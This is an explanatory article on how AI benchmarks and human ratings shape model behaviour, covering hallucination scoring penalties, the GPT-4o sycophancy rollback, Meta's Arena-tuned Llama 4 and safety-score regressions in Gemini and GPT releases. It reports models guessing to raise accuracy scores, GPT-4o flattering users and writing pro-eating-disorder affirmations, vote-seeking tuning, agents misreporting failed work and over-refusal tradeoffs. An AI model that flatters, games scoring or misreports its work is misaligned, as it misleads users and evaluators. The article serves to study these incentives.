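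The scoring explains why models keep making things up, but they start doing so in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. To produce valid answers, a model must in effect be able to tell valid answers from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate when classifying them as valid or invalid. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true. Later training can teach the model to abstain in such cases, so hallucination isn't inevitable, but abstaining lowers the model's accuracy score.

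### Choosing the penalty

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention earns 0, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence *t*, set that fraction equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

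For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2 here by mistake.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

Applying this rule to OpenAI's figures gives the following scores per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Penalty | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
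|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

o4-mini scores higher than the other model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. At the higher penalties, both models score lower than they would have by answering nothing, but neither had been told that wrong answers would lose points.

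Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that existing, widely used benchmarks should adopt this approach. A student who knows the marking scheme can decide when to guess, and a model could do the same.

### Telling the model the rules

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), an updated version of the argument, published in *Nature*. They first repeated the SimpleQA comparison with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Without instructions about scoring, o4-mini again had the higher accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, which suggests that it had at least as much factual knowledge as o4-mini.

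In the same experiment, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so abstaining was justified on most of those questions.

Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

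| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on the net score.

When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it has little to do with abstention. At that penalty the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of two answers.

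Adding an instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 71%. So about a quarter of the original gap between the two models came from Claude's greater willingness to abstain.

### Objections to the penalty

The rule works as intended only if a model has a fair idea of how likely it is to be right, and current models often don't. In the 2026 experiment, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered without the check, even though the prompt told them the scoring rule, so they would have done better to answer nothing. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of both papers, blames this partly on training that treats "I don't know" as just another error. If he is right, poor calibration is a reason to change the scoring, since accuracy alone would never reveal the problem.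 But it also means a developer can't fix a model just by adding a sentence about penalties to the prompt.

It is also unclear what the penalty should be. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a test that states a threshold is less like ordinary use. The right threshold also depends on how much harm an error could do. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented load limit for a lift could be dangerous. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but do not put numbers on the differences.

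Some users would probably rather have a guess than nothing, especially if the model labels it as a guess. A test that marks answers only as right, wrong or abstained has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1837, but check". If users rate confident answers more highly, training on their ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could also bring back the guessing that the penalty was meant to remove.

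Penalties for wrong answers can also reward models for answering too rarely. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a factual benchmark with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and only three models scored above zero. A useless program that replied "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have come fourth.

### How models rank when wrong answers cost points

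That benchmark is AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining. The company also publishes accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't get right.

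At launch, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports the same accuracy for GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore got about 49 of every 100 questions wrong and Grok 4 about 39, which gave them net scores of roughly −10 and 0.

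In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis still had different models leading on accuracy (GPT-5.5, at 57%) and on hallucination (Grok 4.20, with the lowest rate, 17%). By December, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Those two numbers imply that it got about 12 of every 100 questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21 it didn't get right, whereas the lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, and LFM3-1.7B may simply be good at recognising its limits, which OpenAI argues can be easier for a small model.

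Fable 5.2's lead depends on the penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of 3, its answers would score about 43, just behind the 44 for a hypothetical model that got only 50% right and had Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate. At a penalty of 1, that hypothetical model would score 48. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if it knew about the higher penalty, so its actual score on such a test could differ.

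Knowing more has probably reduced wrong answers at least as much as better abstention has. GPT-5 got about half the questions wrong in 2025, and Fable 5.2 got about an eighth wrong on a later version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed many easy questions. Kalai and colleagues would reply that some questions can't be answered, however much a model knows or however well it searches, so it has to be able to abstain on those.

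### Which scores developers publish

Tests that penalise wrong answers have become more visible. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, noted that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience among its tests of factuality. Artificial Analysis also added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of several benchmarks. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, in the same revision.

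However, the index uses two separate AA-Omniscience measures instead of the net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. This weighting discourages a very accurate model from guessing, even though accuracy counts for more. Take a model that gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. It earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in total. If it turned one abstention into a right answer, its total would fall slightly, to 10.0 (8.0 plus 2.0), because its 12 wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Turning an abstention into a wrong answer would lower its score by about a quarter of a point. So a model at this level has no incentive to guess on this part of the index, and little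 incentive to answer even when it is sure.

Guessing can still raise the score elsewhere in the index. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts for another 10% and gives credit only for right answers. The coding tests also give zero to both a failed attempt and an honest admission of failure, so they don't discourage AI agents from misreporting their work. Artificial Analysis argues that unsuccessful coding attempts are often useful, and it has some reason to, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Harvey LAB-AA, one of its tests outside the index, is stricter: an agent prepares legal documents and gets zero for a task if they contain any material hallucination, even if the work is otherwise perfect.

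Developers publish both accuracy and net scores. Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3 in 2025, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Anthropic reports net scores in system cards, including those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, but it is less clear that net scores have become headline benchmarks. The choice of score affects which model looks better. Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 on accuracy, but Anthropic reported a slightly lower net score for it.

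## GPT-4o and Llama 4 in April 2025: tuning models to human ratings

Developers also score models by asking people which answers they like. Votes on single answers can reward flattery, length and enthusiasm, much as a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing. This caused problems for OpenAI and Meta in April 2025. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to please voters on a public ranking site and advertised that version's score, but released a different version.

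### The GPT-4o update

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

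A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one. Two new rewards, each with a weight of 0.3, are both 0.4 higher for the flattering answer. Adding one of them reduces the honest answer's lead of 0.2 by 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4), so training still favours honesty. Adding both reduces it by 0.24, so training favours flattery. Staff who tested the new rewards one at a time would have seen the honest answer score higher both times.

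The update then did well in most of OpenAI's release review. Its results on fixed sets of test prompts, including those about behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. But one of the main measures in these A/B tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward had just trained the model to improve, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had become better.

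OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their main concern was its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

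The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Some of the flattery was dangerous rather than just silly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retells a case that Bloomberg reported. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI's accounts don't estimate how many people the update harmed, and the number would be hard to establish. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which examines the episode, was prompted by a newspaper article about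 people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling". Some reports of ChatGPT reinforcing users' delusions predate the April update, so the update can't account for all of them.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. Both remedies still rely on what users like, though over a longer period a user has more chance to notice that flattering advice was bad. In the second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed the new reward, the testers' doubts and its decision to launch despite them.

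### New launch rules and GPT-5

The most important change that OpenAI announced on 2 May was to make behaviour problems launch-blocking. The rule covers hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, and it applies even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measurement or testers' impressions. It would have allowed the testers' doubts to stop the April update. OpenAI didn't say how strong such impressions have to be or who weighs them, so the rule still leaves a lot to judgement. The company has since used a launch-blocking result to withhold a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

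OpenAI also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly
- test more thoroughly whether models follow its published guidelines for their behaviour
- announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

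GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first big test of whether OpenAI could reduce sycophancy by training. After the April update, OpenAI had adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use, but it notes that changing a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does. For GPT-5, it graded answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad answer, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for its replacement, gpt-5-main, and 0.040 for the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. In early A/B tests with real users, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

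The fixed test may exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI used the same kind of grade to train the model and to report its results. A model trained this way may partly learn to avoid whatever the grader recognises as flattery. The results from real users are better evidence because OpenAI drew those answers at random from ordinary use, although the same kind of grader may have judged them too.

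When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users disliked the new model's cooler manner, and after protests OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It then made GPT-5 friendlier, and it described GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, as warmer by default. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. The protesters may have wanted warmth rather than flattery, since a model can be warm and still tell users that they are wrong. But a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user liked the warmth or the agreement, so training on it will tend to increase both.

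### Llama 4's two versions

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, with weights that anyone could download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena), a website that ranks models by users' votes. The score put Maverick in second place.

The version that people could download was different, and it came 32nd when Arena tested it a week later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* lists GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the older models that beat it. The thirty-place drop overstates the difference, because many models had nearly the same score. The released version was not especially weak at hard problems either. Epoch AI's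 *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release on an index that combines many capability tests. Because Meta never released the experimental version, outsiders couldn't test whether the tuning had improved anything except its ability to win votes.

Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the company had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder reported that the experimental model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. Arena also promised to tighten its rules, in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025).

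Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users saw on other services to software that still needed adjusting. In a podcast interview that Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the released version was not tuned for Arena, "so it's further down". *Llama 4*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, called the advertised results "fake" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model that produced them.

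Arena probably deserves some of the blame. Its founders' published policy (LMSYS, 2024) limited the public leaderboard to models that other people could use, and the experimental Maverick doesn't seem to have qualified.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

An Arena user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a positive strength π_i and assumes that

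P(*i* beats *j*) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, using a standard statistical method called logistic regression. It publishes them on a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of *d* points means winning with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decisive votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%. A small difference in rating can therefore move a model several places in the ranking even when voters would hardly notice a difference in the answers.

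The method treats each vote as a judgement of the whole answer, including its length and layout. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) separates these from the content by adding style to the regression. It measures length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates how much a longer answer helps a model win, and the corrected rating leaves that advantage out. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

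*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also measured the effects of tone and emojis. Length still had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of headings, the next largest among the formatting features. Before any correction, very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and slightly negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them for fun. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own. Correcting for all these features lowered the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

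Arena's earlier correction, for length and formatting only, had moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. That was still far above the released version's 32nd place, so the tuning must have changed more than length and formatting. It may have made the answers more enthusiastic, or better in ways that users valued. The correction doesn't show which, because longer answers are sometimes better, for example when a model writes out its reasoning, and correcting for length may then remove credit for substance too.

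Voters may also prefer a well-presented answer to a correct one. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Developers can easily pass such preferences on to a model without meaning to. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that people and AI graders both favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also reports that biased examples can significantly skew a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, even when they make up less than 1% of the training data.

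### Private testing and the best of 27

A company can also raise its rating by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that a few large companies were testing several anonymous versions of their models at once and could keep the scores private. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10, and no academic laboratory tested any. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies. They began the study after noticing that their own model appeared in fewer Arena comparisons than its rivals did.

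Testing many versions raises the best score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose each has a true rating of μ, and random variation in the votes adds an error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest of *n* scores is

μ + *c*_n σ

where *c*_n is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. A company that publishes the best of 27 will thus, on average, claim a rating two standard deviations above the truth. The first few versions add most of the gain.

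An experiment by Singh and colleagues indicates how large σ can be. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, σ is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high. A model with that lead wins only about 53% of votes, but the lead could move it up several places.

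Real versions also differ in how much voters like them. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1059 and the other 1097, with nine models in between. Noise could explain part of that gap. Their simulation is less helpful, because they put the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Companies that test more versions on Arena also collect more users' prompts. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts with one version and 19.4% with three. Arena also shows some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the smaller company Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable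 weights shared 29.7%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues measured how much this data could help by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other examples. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the test of exam knowledge.

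| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while exam knowledge fell slightly. Training on Arena data therefore taught the model to write answers that win on Arena-style prompts, without making it more knowledgeable. The experiment doesn't establish whether people, too, would have preferred those answers.

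### Arena's rebuttal and later rules

Arena disputed most of this. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes its best score benefits from this noise.

Arena's stronger objection was that the effect is small. In its own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 versions raised the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. By the formula above, this implies a σ of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27. The two estimates differ mostly because they assume different amounts of noise, which halves when the number of votes quadruples. Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These votes play no part in choosing the version, so the gain from a lucky score gradually disappears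 from the rating.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that appears to come from Arena, adds that choosing a version that really is better isn't bias, since a benchmark ought to help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if "better" means better for users. On Arena it means more likely to win a vote, and a company that picks from 27 versions may well pick one whose answers are longer and more enthusiastic. Fresh votes won't remove that advantage, because the new voters like such answers too. The experimental Maverick's lead over the released version probably came mainly from this kind of tuning and selection, and only a little from luck.

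On fairness, Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also denied having an "unstated policy", saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. However, it promised in the same reply to "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests the published rules hadn't made this clear.

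One dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper gave open models only 8.8% of the data when the true figure was 40.9%. In the paper's current version, fully open-source models account for 8.9% and models with downloadable weights but fewer other freedoms account for 29.7%, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also objected, with more reason, that the 112% gain came from ArenaHard, where an AI judge replaces the voters. Singh and colleagues reply that ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with Arena's, but that correlation might weaken for models trained specifically on Arena conversations.

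Arena has since changed many of its rules. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes and reduces the benefit of having seen old prompts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it also improved how it gives less weight to comparisons between models that appear very often. In September it began labelling a model's score "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release, until the model has enough fresh votes. This rule is stricter than Arena's original plan, which was to apply the label only if a company tested more than ten versions at once.

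Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out rules, in force since April 2026, that address what Meta did. A developer that wants a score listed before the model is available elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it retires. Singh and colleagues had complained that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models and had officially listed only 47 as retired.

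Arena hasn't adopted the first two changes that Singh and colleagues recommended, which were to publish the score of every version tested and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three at a time. Developers can still test many versions privately, withdraw the ones that do badly and release the one that voters like best.

Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched a ranking for AI agents that also uses signs of how the work went, such as whether users had to ask again or expressed disapproval. These measures can reward the wrong thing too. One gave models credit for fixing a mistake as soon as the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it. Arena corrected this in September 2026.

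## Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-6.2: releases made despite lower safety scores

Google and OpenAI have both released models after finding that they did worse than earlier models on some safety measures. Google's tests showed Gemini 2.5 Flash breaking content rules more often than the model it replaced, and OpenAI's tests showed the same for GPT-5.2 Instant on harassment and hate. In November 2026, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and released them after adjusting their boundaries for high-risk requests. These cases differ from the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released without having a test for sycophancy.

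### How Google reports content safety

Google's policy for Gemini covers child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content (such as promoting suicide), harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. During development, automated tests check a model's answers against this policy. Google's model cards give the results as changes from an earlier model, with separate lines for text prompts, prompts in several languages, prompts that contain images, and the tone of the model's refusals. The 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Flash also has a line for following instructions while staying safe, and the Gemini 3 cards have one for unjustified refusals, Google's name for over-refusal.

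A plus sign means more violations on the safety lines but an improvement on the lines for tone and instructions. The figures are changes in percentage points, and Google doesn't give the starting rates. A rise of 4.1 points could take a model from 1% to 5.1%, about five times as many violations, or from 30% to 34.1%, about 14% more.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheaper, less capable model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released a preview in April 2025 and the final version in June. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares both versions with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The preview's violation rate was 4.1 points higher than 2.0 Flash's on text and 9.6 points higher on images. Press coverage concentrated on those two numbers, but the final version's increases were larger, at 8.7 points on text and 12.9 on images. On the multilingual test, the preview did slightly better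 than 2.0 Flash and the final version did slightly worse.

Science and mathematics scores rose sharply over the same period. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to the final version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score on GPQA's science questions rose from 60.1% to 82.8%, and the score on a mathematics competition rose from 27.5% to 72.0%. Some of this gain probably comes from letting the new model reason before it answers, since Google tested the old one without that step. Accuracy on SimpleQA, the factual quiz, fell from 29.9% to 26.9%.

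Google attributes the lower scores partly to training Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions, which made the new models more willing to answer prompts that older ones "may have incorrectly refused". The score for following instructions safely rose by 33.5 points and the score for tone by 12.7, although Google still listed a "preachy" manner among the model's faults. Google's staff also read the answers that the automated tests had flagged and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages that users had explicitly asked for, often in creative writing such as historical fiction.

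A news article, *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, described the results as a sign of growing tension between following instructions and enforcing policy. That seems right, because a model that gets better at doing what people ask will also get better at writing hateful speech on request, unless it is trained just as thoroughly to refuse such requests.

Evaluators outside the development team also ran what Google calls assurance evaluations, using prompts hidden from the developers so that nobody could tune the model to pass them. They found "similar safety performance" to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed this evidence and decided to release the model. The assurance result supports the view that false positives inflated the automated figures. But Google DeepMind published no numbers for it, so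 it could also mean that the test is too coarse to detect a change of a few points.

Critics complained that Google had published too little about the failures for anyone else to judge them. They had also objected earlier that spring, Fortune (2025) reported, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, which they called a breach of promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. When a card appeared some weeks later, Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called it "meager". He told Fortune that the lack of red-teaming results suggested Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release, but said it might have finished them and be withholding the results until the model left preview.

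### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Later model cards mostly report improvement. The table adds results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). Figures are changes in percentage points, and a negative figure is an improvement in every column except tone.

| Model | Compared with | Text | Several languages | Images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
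| 2.5 Flash preview | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 | +10.1 | not listed |
| 2.5 Flash final | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.7 | not listed |
| 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |

The model cards don't specify whether a positive number in the last column is an improvement. Google calls Gemini 3 Pro's +3.7 "non-egregious", a phrase it otherwise uses only for results that got worse, so the model probably refused more harmless requests than its predecessor. If so, some of its large gain on text came from extra caution. Gemini 3 Flash broke the rules less often on text and images and also refused fewer harmless requests. It got worse only on the multilingual test, by a negligible amount. Only months earlier, Google had attributed Gemini 2.5 Flash's decline partly to a greater willingness to answer.

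Google's summaries make its safety results sound better than its figures do. Its summary for Gemini 3 Pro says that the model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro "across both safety and tone", although the newer model did worse on images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, makes the same claim about a model whose violation rate on text had risen by 0.1 points, which is too small a change to matter but isn't an improvement. In May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card reported a further fall of 3.9 points on text and 2.6 points across languages.

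Text violations in Google's Flash models went up by 8.7 points, then down by 3.1 and 3.9. These changes can't reliably be added to give a net rise of 1.7 points from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns that the numbers in one model card aren't comparable with those in another. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the cards whether Google ever fully reversed the 2025 increase.

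For Gemini 4, Google has written much more about severe dangers. Most of the first ninety pages of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deal with weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. They include a method for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which a violation rate doesn't measure. Google has been slower to cover its newest models. It announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October 2026, but in early November Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had a card only for Argon. On 18 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced another model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* and promoted its performance in coding and analysis at a lower cost.

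### GPT-5.2 Instant

OpenAI publishes each model's scores instead of the changes between models, so readers can see the level a score fell from. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came in an Instant version, which answers quickly, and a Thinking version, which reasons before answering. On OpenAI's tests of forbidden content, the Instant version's score fell from 0.836 to 0.770 for harassment and from 0.897 to 0.802 for hate, but rose in other categories.

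A score of 1 would mean that no answer broke the policy, so the failure rate is 1 minus the score. The declines look larger as failure rates. Failures on harassment rose from 16.4% to 23.0%, and failures on hate nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%.

OpenAI's short introduction to the system card, *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), doesn't mention the declines or argue for releasing the model despite them. It describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI generally treats such scores as only "one part" of its decisions about safety and release, according to its public page of safety results, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what outweighed a doubling of failures on hate.

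In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it tests content safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because that is how most people use the model, and capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that the headline benchmark and the content score in one announcement can describe the same model at different reasoning settings. Someone who reads only the benchmarks learns how the model performs at a setting most people don't use.

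### GPT-6.2

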